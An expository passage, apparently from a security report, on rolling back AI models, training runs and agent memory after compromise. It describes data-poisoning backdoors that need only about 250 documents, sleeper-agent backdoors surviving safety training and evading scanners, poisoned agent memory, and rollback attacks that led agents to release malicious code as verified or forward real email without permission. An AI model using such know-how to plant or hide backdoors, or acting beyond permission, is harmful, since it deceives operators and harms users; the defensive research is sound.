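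*MammothDP* (2026) comes closer to protecting a model itself. It trains decision trees on private data and uses a chain of hashes, much like Memoir's, to detect an old saved state. That state includes the model and its remaining privacy budget, a limit on how much the model may reveal about the data. Restoring an older state would let someone use the same budget twice.

Stale weights can also spread by accident. In some reinforcement learning systems, the trainer produces new weights at every step, and a new server copies them from one that is already running. *ModelLess* (2026) lets a server act as the source only if it has successfully generated text with those weights and its snapshot matches the weights in GPU memory. This guards against faults but would probably not stop an attacker who controlled the source.

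Monitoring the model registry, the store from which servers fetch models, is simpler. Servers often fetch whichever version has a label such as "production", so an attacker can cause a rollback by moving that label to an older version. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends an alert whenever anyone except the authorised release account changes a label. It also recommends checking that each model came from a known, successful build, but version 7 would pass that check.

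### When the developer needs the old version

The invoice company's servers now refuse anything below version 8. If the new model in version 8 started approving inflated invoices, the staff would want the old model back, but the servers would reject version 7. The rule meant to stop an attacker would then keep the company on the harmful version. Burke and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of earlier systems, which treat every rollback as malicious.

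Lowering the minimum to 7 would be a poor solution. A hardware counter cannot go down, and if the minimum is a software setting, every server would accept the flawed filter again. Attackers would also have a reason to target whoever can change the setting.

The company can instead reissue the parts it still trusts under a new number.

| Part | Version 7 | Version 8 | Version 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
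| Model | Old model, works properly | New model, approves inflated invoices | Old model, copied from version 7 |
| Filter | Flawed | Repaired | Repaired, copied from version 8 |
| After servers install version 9 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

The model file in version 9 has the same hash as in version 7, but the company has reviewed it again and signed a new manifest. The counter moves from 8 to 9, and the servers then reject versions 7 and 8.

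Version 9 needs the repaired filter. If it were an exact copy of version 7, the company would have restored the old flaw itself, and the attacker could exploit it again. The freshness check would still pass, because it shows only that the company currently approves a version, not that it is safe. The staff also need to test the old model with the repaired filter, because the two may never have run together. If the original flaw had been in the model itself, there would be no separate part to replace, and the company might need a clerk to approve every payment until it had retrained the model.

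Burke and colleagues built a system called REBOUND that records each rollback as a new version that reuses old contents, with a note of where they came from. The company can also bar a particular file or release, so it could bar the flawed filter while keeping the old model available.

REBOUND also protects the list of possible rollback points. Otherwise, an attacker could show the administrator an old, correctly signed list from before the company barred a bad version, and the administrator might choose that version in good faith. REBOUND therefore combines the version records, the list of rollback points and the audit log into a single hash and ties it to the latest counter value, so an old list no longer matches.

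In tests on a system for building and releasing ordinary software, REBOUND added less than a second to the build time of simple projects and less than 5% to that of complex ones. The researchers did not test it on AI models. REBOUND leaves the company to decide who may order a rollback and when, so someone with a stolen administrator account could still order a harmful one, although they could not remove it from the log.

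Speed matters in a rollback, so the company could prepare for one whenever it fixes a security flaw. When it releases version 8, it could also test the old model with the repaired filter, so that releasing that combination as version 9 would need only a final review and a signature. Some providers keep old versions running for the same reason. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that runs old and new versions side by side for its guardrails, the filters around a model. This makes rollback easier, but an old filter with a known flaw should not remain available to anyone who can redirect traffic to it.

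Strict freshness checks can also make deletion more damaging. If an attacker deletes every copy of version 8, the company still has version 7, but its servers won't load it. The current version therefore needs the strongest protection against deletion, and the people who can sign a replacement need to be reachable.

### Why open weights cannot be withdrawn

All these defences depend on the software that loads the model. If the invoice company had published version 7 as open weights, anyone who had downloaded it could run it on their own machine, with no counter or version check. The company could release version 8, warn people about version 7 and ask hosting sites to remove it. These steps would help users who want the current version and whose software checks for it, but someone who wants the old flaw could still run version 7 and share copies.

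A developer has more control over encrypted weights. In the service Li and colleagues built, an adapter's owner releases the decryption key only after checking the environment that will run the adapter. The owner could block the use of an outdated adapter by refusing to release its key, unless someone had already copied the key or the decrypted weights. With open weights, the developer has no key to withhold, so it needs to look for serious flaws before publishing them.

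## Finding a rollback point older than the compromise

When a release introduces a fault, the release date shows how far back to go. But suppose a fraudster plants false bank details in the invoice company's supplier records and nobody notices for weeks. Every nightly copy made after the change contains them. These copies may be intact, correctly signed and safe from deletion, but restoring any of them would also restore the false details. The company needs a copy from before the change, and it may already have discarded the last such copy.

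### How long copies need to last

An operator has to keep copies for longer than it takes to notice a compromise. Suppose an operator makes a copy at the end of each day and keeps the latest 14. An attacker gets in on day 1, and the staff find out on day 20. The operator then has copies from days 7 to 20, all of them compromised. Its backup system discarded the last clean copy, from day 0, at the end of day 14, six days before the staff found out.

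To be sure of having a clean copy, the company needs

retention period ≥ detection delay + response time + interval between copies.

The detection delay here is 19 days. The company makes copies daily, so the last clean copy may be almost a day older than the compromise. Even if staff stop the automatic deletion as soon as they discover the attack, the company needs to keep copies for 20 days, which means 21 daily copies. If staff take two days to stop the deletion, the company needs 23.

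Spacing the copies out takes less storage than keeping more of them. The company could keep seven daily, four weekly and three monthly copies, which is still 14 in total but reaches back about three months. In the example, the newest clean copy would be at most a week older than the compromise, so the company would lose some good records but could still recover.

Nobody knows in advance how long a compromise will go undetected. OpenAI took about four days to release the sycophantic GPT-4o, notice the fault and decide on a full rollback, and that fault was visible to anyone who used the model. A hidden fault could go unnoticed for much longer, so it is worth keeping a few copies indefinitely, such as every released model and the agent's memory at each release.

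Training runs need the same precaution. A run that saves a checkpoint every hour and keeps the latest 14 can recover from a crash, but it can go back only 14 hours. Developers can keep one checkpoint a week for much longer, although they will not want to keep many because each takes up several terabytes.

### How few poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Poisoned training data makes a clean checkpoint especially hard to find, because the harmful documents may be scattered through the whole run. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

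Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

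The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern for agents that learn to make hidden tool calls.

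The study taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more examples. Its largest model was much smaller than today's leading models. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors from pre-training would survive realistic safety training, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

Their numbers still show why rollback is difficult. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a run that saves 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. The chance that all 250 come after the first checkpoint is 0.99^250, or about 8%, so there is about a 92% chance that the model trained on at least one poisoned document before the run saved its first checkpoint.

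### Why restoring the weights may not be enough

Restoring a checkpoint from before the first poisoned document removes the backdoor, but if the developer resumes from the saved position in the same data, the model reads the same poisoned documents and learns the backdoor again. A later checkpoint has a similar problem when the poisoned documents are scattered randomly through the data. A model that has read 100 of the 250 poisoned documents may not respond to the trigger yet, but it will read the other 150 when training continues.

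In another experiment, Souly and colleagues showed how easily a sound checkpoint can be compromised. They took a public checkpoint from halfway through the training of Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued training it on a mix of clean and poisoned data. This taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. After a short stretch of this training, the trigger worked almost every time.

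The developer therefore has to remove the poisoned documents before resuming. If it can't identify them all, it can discard the whole source they came from, such as one website or one contractor's work. A filter that misses some may still help if few enough remain. With 500 poisoned documents, a filter that removes half leaves 250, which was enough to create a backdoor in the main experiment. One that removes 90% leaves 50, fewer than the 100 that failed to create one. But 100 is not a safe limit, because another kind of backdoor might need fewer.

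The invoice company has the same problem on a smaller scale if it fine-tunes its model every month on past invoices and the clerks' decisions. If some of those decisions were fraudulent, restoring last month's model will help only until the next round of fine-tuning.

### Trying to train a backdoor out

If a developer has no clean checkpoint, further training may not remove the backdoor. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the next. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times.

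*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how backdoors that researchers had deliberately planted in models could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on inputs that only resembled the trigger, so it looked safer than it was. Because the backdoors were planted, the result is not evidence that ordinary models develop them.

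In later work, Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, and one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two later. They had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no conclusion about the cause. Clean training may eventually remove some backdoors, but the developer can't tell in advance how much is needed.

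### Poisoned agent memory

An agent's memory can be compromised in one session and cause harm in a later one. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice company's work. On 30 May an agent reads a supplier's document in which an attacker has planted a payment instruction, supposedly valid until 30 June. The agent saves the instruction but leaves out the end date. On 13 July it follows the saved instruction and sends a payment to the wrong account.

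The delay is 44 days. If the company discovered the payment the same day and restored the agent's memory from 12 July, the false rule would still be there. To remove it, the company would need a copy from 29 May or earlier.

MemSecBench tested 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and language model. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of runs, and in 50.3% it then caused the harm the attacker intended. These figures cover only content that had already reached the agent, so they don't measure how often attacks happen.

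The researchers also asked each poisoned agent to clean up its own memory. In 56.1% of the poisoned cases, the agent removed the malicious content and kept every benign memory the case required. Self-repair is therefore unreliable, though the results varied a lot between memory systems.

Few researchers have studied rollback for agents. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related topics, and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving memories. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The 27 is a rough estimate, because two people who classified a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The count also combines undoing a stored memory, undoing a half-finished task and reversing an external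 effect such as a payment, which is much harder.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory every time the agent writes to it. The user can go back to a numbered version or describe the version they want in ordinary language, for example by asking to undo a particular update.

Restoring the snapshot worked much better than telling the model to ignore what it had learned since. The researchers asked three models questions about an earlier point in long conversations. With only an instruction, they scored at most 2.8% on a standard measure of answer accuracy. After ChronoMem restored the memory, they scored between 31.3% and 38.5%. An operator who discovers a poisoned memory should remove it, not just tell the agent to disregard it.

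Finding the right snapshot from a description was much less reliable. ChronoMem chose exactly the right version in 20.5% of cases on one set of conversations and 33.4% on another, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 39.4%. An operator who knows the date of the compromise should select a version by number. ChronoMem also discards the later versions after a rollback, so a wrong choice could destroy good memories and evidence of the attack. The invoice company would need to copy the whole history elsewhere before trying a rollback. Su and colleagues mention poisoning as a reason for building the system but did not test it on poisoned memories.

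### Rolling back everything or repairing part of it

A full rollback replaces the agent's whole memory with an earlier copy. The operator needs to know when the compromise began but not which memories are bad, because the rollback removes everything written after that copy. If the invoice company rolled back to 29 May, its agent would lose six weeks of supplier preferences and corrections.

Selective repair removes the bad memories and any summaries, plans or other memories the agent derived from them, then repeats the affected work. It keeps more than a full rollback does, but any bad content the operator fails to identify stays in place.

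Wang, Yu and colleagues built a system that traces these copies (*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, 2026). The agent must record which memories and tool results it used for each claim, plan and action. The system follows these records forward from a known bad memory. It keeps any step that also has support from a source it considers sound, and repeats the steps that affect the final answer.

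The paper compares several repair methods on 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support. A repair succeeded if the agent then gave the right answer. A second test repeated the question in a fresh session to see whether the fault came back. The fourth column below combines the two results.

| Method | Right answer after repair | Fault returned among repaired cases | Repaired and stayed repaired | Benign memories kept | Average model calls |
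|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Have a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Remove bad memories and replay affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Remove bad memories and replay nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

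Selective replay gave the most correct answers immediately and took fairly few model calls, but the fault often came back. Replaying nearly everything produced more lasting repairs but took about four times as many calls. Most companies would probably accept 18 extra model calls to repair an agent that sends payments. The returning faults were concentrated among out-of-date memories that the agent had failed to replace, and 78.1% of those faults came back.

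Wang and colleagues gave every method the list of bad memories in advance and ran each configuration once. Their rule also keeps a step if one apparently sound source supports even part of it. An attacker could exploit this by planting two false memories that support the same payment. If the staff found only one, the system would treat the other as sound evidence and might keep the plan to make the payment.

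Unlike erasing the memory, a rollback keeps everything from before the chosen date. *Selective Revocation and Replay*, a self-published manuscript by Uyar, provides the most direct comparison between rollback and selective replay, in a small test with eight series of tasks. In its version of rollback, the agent returns to an earlier checkpoint and repeats the later work without the malicious input. When the agent stored separate memories, both methods stopped the attack completely and preserved 75% of the useful information tested. Rollback took 17 model calls and selective replay took 9, compared with 8 in runs with no repair, so the repair itself seems to have added about nine calls for rollback and one for selective replay.

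The advantage disappeared when the agent kept a running summary. A summary mixes good and bad information, so the system could not separate them and did a full rollback every time. Uyar also assumed that someone had already identified the malicious input.

Identifying the memory that caused the harm is often the hardest part of finding a rollback point. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes ranking suspicious memories after harm has occurred by estimating how much each contributed and checking whether it fits the pattern of the others. The method greatly reduced the attacks' success in the paper's own tests. When Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version, it removed only 31.1% of the faulty memories, even though it received hints that the other methods did not. However, most of their cases involved outdated or mixed-up memories rather than deliberate attacks, which may partly explain the difference.

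Recording where each memory came from seems more promising. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, describes a test with 30 poisoned entries and seven recovery methods. It scored each method as

score = harmonic mean of (poison removed, useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison returning.

The score is a harmonic mean, which is zero if either of its parts is zero, so doing nothing and erasing everything both score zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best result. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the false entries read like ordinary facts. The test favours deletion by source, because the format includes a field for the source. Deletion by source also failed to clear one of the five kinds of poison, which mixed true and false information. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) identifies such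 mixing as a central difficulty in making an agent forget selectively.

If the invoice company has good records and has traced the attack to one document, it can remove what came from that document and replay the affected work. A full rollback is safer if the company knows only that someone had access to the memory for six weeks.

### Working out when the compromise began

Logs are usually the best starting point. A log of changes to supplier records may show exactly when the false bank details appeared and which account entered them. For an agent, the useful date is when it saved the bad memory, not when it acted on it. For a training run, the developer needs a record of the documents used at each step to find the first poisoned one and choose a checkpoint from before that step.

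The company has to store its logs where the attacker can't alter them, and keep them at least as long as its backups. Even then, the earliest sign that somebody finds in the logs may come after the compromise began. An attacker who changed a bank account on day 8 may have stolen the password on day 1 and made other changes in between. The staff should look for earlier activity from the same login and, if they are still unsure, roll back further than the first known change requires.

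The staff can also test the copies by restoring each one on an isolated machine. They could compare its supplier details with signed contracts, or run the fixed set of invoices from the restoration drills and check the results against the recorded answers, provided those answers date from before the compromise.

If every copy after a certain date shows the fault, staff can find the first bad copy without testing them all. They can test the middle copy, then search the earlier half if it shows the fault or the later half if it doesn't, and repeat. With 21 copies, this takes at most five tests. It can give the wrong date if the attacker removed the evidence for a few days, or if the fault appears only occasionally.

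The last checkpoint that passes a backdoor test may still have been trained on poisoned data. A model learns a backdoor gradually, so it may train on many poisoned documents before it responds to the trigger. Developers can find a safer rollback point by using the training log to identify a checkpoint saved before the first poisoned document was used, provided they have identified all the poisoned documents.

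### Why a checkpoint that passes may still be compromised

Testing for a backdoor works well if staff know the trigger, perhaps because they caught the attack in progress. If they don't know it, they may never try the right input. The German-switching models stayed in English when Souly and colleagues tried phrases similar to the trigger. Checking only the agent's replies may also miss a backdoor. In *SilentCall*, the user saw the same reply with and without the trigger, so the attack could be detected only by inspecting the tool calls.

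Some newer methods examine the model's internal values instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues used a simple probe, a calculation on those values, to recognise inputs likely to set off the harmful behaviour in the sleeper-agent models. The probe worked even though the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to the hidden trigger in a copy of a sleeper agent. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, so an engineer who checked only the model's answers would have seen nothing wrong.

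*Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports that a scanner from Microsoft found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but it leaves a real risk when there is already reason for suspicion. Suppose a checkpoint dates from around the time of a known intrusion, and the staff think there is a 50% chance that it contains a backdoor. If the scanner misses 5 backdoors in 41 and finds nothing, the chance falls to

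(0.5 × 5/41) / (0.5 × 5/41 + 0.5) ≈ 11%.

The true risk could be higher if the attacker designed the backdoor to evade the scanner. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A clean scan is a reason to prefer a checkpoint, but an older one with a well-documented history may be safer than a newer one that has only passed a scan.

### Restoring in stages

Since some doubt usually remains, staff can restore the system in stages. They start with the newest copy they have good reason to trust, on a machine that can't send payments. They then add back later records in batches and check each against a source outside the compromised system. To check a changed bank account, they call the supplier on a number from the original contract. If a known sign of the attack reappears after a batch, they have narrowed down where it came from.

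This also recovers much of the work that a full rollback would lose. If the company rolls back to day 0 and finds 60 later changes to supplier records, it can confirm and re-enter the genuine ones. Routine changes such as a new telephone number could wait, but the company needs to check a changed bank account before the next payment.

The agent can return gradually. At first it could recommend payments while a clerk decides and sends them. If its recommendations match the clerk's decisions for a few weeks, the company could let it pay invoices below a low limit on its own, then raise the limit over time. A backdoor with a rare trigger could stay hidden throughout this trial, but a low limit would reduce the loss if it were triggered. The company also has to keep the clean copy until the trial is over, because it might otherwise be deleted on the normal schedule before staff discover they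 need it again.

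## Why a correctly restored agent can be unsafe to resume

An agent restored from a clean, genuine checkpoint can still do harm when it resumes work. Suppose an invoice arrives with the wrong bank details and a clerk corrects the file. The invoice agent checks the corrected invoice against the order and notes in its conversation that it is safe to pay. After an unrelated fault, staff restore the invoice folder from a copy made before the correction, but leave the conversation unchanged. Every file is restored exactly, so the folder again holds the invoice with the wrong bank details. The agent relies on its earlier note and pays the invoice using those details.

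### What each kind of checkpoint restores

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and sorted them into three groups by recovery boundary. The table gives an example of each.

| Recovery boundary | Example | What a checkpoint holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | LangGraph, a library for building agents as a series of steps | Messages, intermediate results and the steps still to run | Files and running programs |
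| Workspace | Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor | Project files, linked to a position in the task history | Running programs and files outside the project |
| Whole machine | E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in isolated machines called sandboxes | The sandbox's files and memory, including running programs | Everything outside the sandbox |

LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every step. If a developer resumes from an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph keeps the results up to that point and reruns every later step, including model and tool calls. Cline saves a checkpoint automatically after the agent changes a file or runs a terminal command, and users can restore the files, the task history or both. E2B takes a snapshot only when the developer's program requests one. One snapshot can start several sandboxes, which is useful for experiments but also makes the forking attack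 described earlier easier.

A checkpoint can also miss files within the area it covers. Hermes, a general-purpose agent made by Nous Research, saves the workspace but skips any file larger than 10 MB. After a rollback, the workspace may contain old versions of small files alongside newer versions of large ones.

Even a whole-machine snapshot leaves out the bank, the mail server and the supplier's systems. A snapshot can also miss part of the agent. If a developer runs the agent on one machine and uses a sandbox only for its tools, a snapshot of the sandbox won't include the agent's conversation.

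### Parts from different times

Wu and colleagues model an agent as a set of components that change independently, such as the conversation, the files and the programs the agent has started. A checkpoint covers some of these components, which we can call K. After a rollback, the agent resumes from the combination

X = (s_i for each component i in K, ρ_j for each component j outside K, W_now).

Here s_i is the saved state of a component that the checkpoint covers, ρ_j is whatever state another component is in, and W_now is the outside world at the time of the rollback. A component outside K may have kept working since the checkpoint, so its state is too new, or it may have crashed and restarted from its original settings, so its state is too old.

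Suppose the invoice company rolls its agent back at noon to a nine o'clock checkpoint that covers only the conversation. The agent then has its nine o'clock conversation, the noon version of its files and a bank account already reduced by the morning's payments. A currency program that crashed and restarted may be using last month's exchange rates. These four states never existed together before the rollback.

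Such a mixture is often harmless, but it becomes dangerous when the agent relies on a decision that was valid only in the original circumstances. Wu and colleagues define execution continuity as the requirement that the security-relevant states, decisions, assumptions and effects an agent carries across a rollback be consistent with a history that could have happened without the rollback.

A rollback can break this requirement by creating an impossible combination, such as a passed security check alongside a file that never passed it. It can also create a combination that is possible but lets the agent do something it shouldn't. For example, the state just before a payment is valid, but if the agent is restored to it after the payment has gone out, it could use the same approval again.

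An attacker can exploit these failures without altering a checkpoint. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the product restores agents, can influence some of the agent's instructions or the responses from its tools, and can cause an error that prompts someone to roll back. Signatures and version checks don't stop this attack, because the checkpoint is genuine and the operator chose it.

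### Five ways a restored agent can go wrong

The paper identifies five failures. The examples in the table are adapted from its own.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing state | The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs to resume safely | An agent validates a settings file, then a crash wipes the folder. The checkpoint brings back the validation, but the system rebuilds the folder with an older file that nobody validated |
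| Inconsistent state | The checkpoint covers the necessary parts but restores them from different moments | The conversation is from after a security fix passed its tests, and the code is from before the fix |
| Changed external state | The agent relies on an outside fact that is no longer true | A restored mailing list for confidential documents includes someone who has since left the company |
| Different outcome on replay | The agent repeats a step and gets a different result | A random selection of tests finds a bug, but the selection made after the rollback misses it |
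| Forgotten external effect | The rollback erases the record of something the agent did outside its boundary | An agent creates a cloud access key, forgets it and creates another. The first key still works, but nobody is keeping track of it |

Missing and inconsistent state can look alike to a user, but missing state requires a checkpoint that covers more, while inconsistent state requires one whose parts match. The paper's criterion for a match is that if one saved component reflects an event, the others must reflect everything that led to it. In the security fix example, the conversation reflects a test that passed because of the fix, but the restored code doesn't contain the fix, so the two don't match.

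A different outcome on replay is especially useful to an attacker who can cause repeated rollbacks. Suppose the invoice company uses a language model to look for fraud, and the model catches a particular fake invoice 80% of the time. If each rollback erases the rejection and the agent processes the invoice again, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 20% for one attempt, 67% for five and 89% for ten.

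A replay can also apply an approval to a different plan from the one approved. A clerk might approve the agent's plan to pay three invoices, but the agent then crashes and writes a slightly different plan on its second attempt. If the approval still applies, it may cover a payment the clerk has never seen.

An agent that forgets an external effect can also repeat it. The researchers caused a duplicate payment this way in LangGraph, and changing the order in which the agent acts and saves did not solve the problem.

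### Two attacks that used genuine checkpoints

In the paper's first attack, a user asked Hermes to remove malicious code from a software repository, check the result and prepare it for release. Hermes removed the code, and the cleaned repository passed a trusted security check. A rollback then restored the malicious version, but Hermes still had the record of the passed check, so it released the malicious version as verified.

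The researchers class this as missing state, because the workspace checkpoint didn't include the agent's record of the check. The attacker controlled only a skill, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and could not change the security check or the checkpoint. A published detector for malicious skills did not flag this one.

The attack requires the user to have checkpoints on and roll back at the wrong moment. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Hermes has left checkpoints off by default since version 2, and most users never use the rollback command. This reduces how many people are exposed but doesn't protect those who rely on the feature.

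In the second attack, Cline's task was to move email from one system to another. It had a disposable mailbox for testing changes and was supposed only to read from the real one. The user had authorised it to set up a forwarding rule on the test mailbox. The mail service applied each command to whichever mailbox was selected. A rollback returned the task history to the point where Cline was about to set up the rule, but the real mailbox was still selected in the mail service. Cline repeated the command intended for the test mailbox and began forwarding real email without permission.

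Wu and colleagues built the mail service for this test, and the user in the test chose to restore only the task history. Restoring Cline's files as well would not have helped, because the mail service stored the mailbox selection. The service would have been safer if it had required every command to name its mailbox, because the repeated command would then have gone to the test mailbox again.

### How often the failures occurred

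To measure how common the failures are, the researchers took 347 task traces, which are records of agents carrying out set tasks. Of these, 241 came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involved operating systems, databases and a simulated household. The researchers ran the tasks under five frameworks, with DeepSeek-V4 as the language model, for a total of 1,735 runs.

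A group of AI agents analysed each run. They recorded what happened, worked out what each step depended on and flagged possible failures. They then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint using the framework's own recovery feature and checked whether the failures occurred. They repeated the later steps three times to see whether the outcomes differed.

The table shows the percentage of runs with each failure. A run could have more than one failure. The figures for individual frameworks are calculated from the paper's counts, with 347 runs per framework.

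| Framework | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed external state | Different outcome on replay | Forgotten external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All five | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

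E2B had no missing or inconsistent state, because it saves the sandbox's files and memory together. Half of its runs still had a different outcome on replay, and about one in six relied on external state that had changed. A larger snapshot therefore solved the two problems with the state it covers, but not the other three.

All the cases of inconsistent state came from Hermes and Cline, the two frameworks that save the workspace. LangGraph and CrewAI, another library for building agents, don't save files, so they lose more state but have less that can become inconsistent. Cline can restore files and task history separately. Hermes restores the chosen version of the files but rewinds the conversation by only one turn, so the files and conversation can easily end up at different points.

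Wu and colleagues also inspected every run by hand and compared their labels with the automated results. They confirmed 98.7% of the failures the AI agents reported, and the agents had found 99.9% of the failures identified by hand. Missing state had the most false alarms, about 40 of its 1,166 reported cases. This agreement shows that the agents applied the paper's definitions accurately.

The researchers then tried to turn 30 of the confirmed failures into attacks, assuming that the attacker controlled a skill the agent used, and all 30 attacks succeeded.

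### Why these are not rates of successful attacks

The study counts a piece of state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, so the figure of 67.2% for missing state does not mean that an attacker could exploit two-thirds of rollbacks. If a rollback loses a temporary file and the agent can't finish compiling a program, that would count as a failure under this definition, but most people would call it a reliability problem. Outcomes also commonly differ on replay because language models rarely do a long task exactly the same way twice, and many of the differences benefit nobody.

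A business agent may have higher rates of some failures than the benchmark found. Most of the benchmark tasks involve local files, databases or simulations, so the agents had few chances to forget a payment or an email. The invoice agent sends payments all day, so its rate of forgotten external effects could be much higher than 2.3%.

Cline's measured rate for changed external state was zero, yet the mail-forwarding attack exploited this failure in Cline. The benchmark tasks evidently didn't create the conditions that trigger it. CrewAI's rate was also zero, which the paper attributes to checkpoints made at the start of a task, although elsewhere it describes CrewAI as saving when a task is complete.

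The random choice of checkpoint also differs from ordinary use. Someone correcting a mistake would probably choose the last checkpoint before it, and an attacker would try to steer them to a particularly harmful one. The measured rates don't correspond to either case.

The 30 successful attacks are better evidence of danger. If the 30 were a random sample and only 90% of confirmed failures were exploitable, the chance of all 30 succeeding would be about 4%. The tests make it likely that an attacker who controls a skill could exploit most of these failures. But each test gave the attacker that control from the start, so the results don't show how often attackers gain it. The paper also doesn't break the results down by how much harm the attacks did.

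### Saving the parts together

The most direct remedy for missing and inconsistent state is to save everything the agent depends on at the same moment, but this can slow tasks down. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Crab* that saving the whole sandbox after every turn (one exchange between the model and its tools) made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine.

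More than 75% of turns change nothing that recovery would need, so their system, Crab, saves only what is necessary. After each turn, it uses the operating system to check what has changed, then saves the files, the running programs, both or neither. It does this while the agent is waiting for the model's next response. If the response arrives first, Crab holds it back until the save is complete, so the agent can't start a new turn before then.

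Because Crab may save files and programs at different times, it also has to record which versions belong together. If the first save produces programs P0 and files F0, the recovery point is (P0, F0). If the next turn changes only the files, the new recovery point is (P0, F1). Crab makes a recovery point available only once all its parts are ready. If a crash interrupts a save, Crab marks that save as failed so nobody can restore it by mistake.

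When the agent itself runs inside the sandbox, Crab doesn't save the agent's memory, because it changes at almost every turn and saving it each time would add a lot of overhead. After a crash, the agent's memory may cover only the first two turns while its files already include the work from the third. Crab therefore replays the recorded model responses to the agent until it has caught up, without carrying out the actions again.

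Wu, Chang and colleagues tested three combinations of agent and benchmark, each on 100 tasks that the agent could normally complete. They replayed recordings of the successful runs, caused one crash at a random point and checked whether the task still ended correctly.

| What the system restored | Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | iFlow, Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
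| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Everything Crab identified as needed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In SWE-bench, agents fix faults in software projects, and success depends mainly on the final files, so restoring the files was enough. Terminal-Bench tasks, however, often depend on a running program, such as a server the agent started earlier. Crab took at most 1.9% longer than a run with no crash and no checkpoints.

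A capable agent can't be relied on to notice and repair what is missing. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, the team compared recordings with a live model that could react to the damage. With only the conversation restored, the live model completed 28% of tasks, compared with 6% for the recordings. With the files restored as well, the live model did worse than the recordings, completing 34% compared with 48%. The researchers explain that an agent may notice the missing state and try to fix it in ways that cause further problems.

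These tests involved crashes, not attacks. Crab restores only the sandbox, and if a crash interrupts a command, Crab resends the command, which could repeat an external action that had already taken effect.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents decide when to return to an earlier checkpoint. At every decision, the system saves the agent's context, which is the text the model works from, and the files in its workspace. An agent that is stuck can choose a checkpoint and restore both the context and the files from it. The agent also writes a summary of what it has learned, which the system adds to the restored context.

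The researchers removed each part of the system in turn and tested the result on 82 long engineering tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Returns the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| No rollback at all | 62.2% |
| Returns both but keeps no summary | 51.2% |
| Returns the context but not the files | 43.9% |

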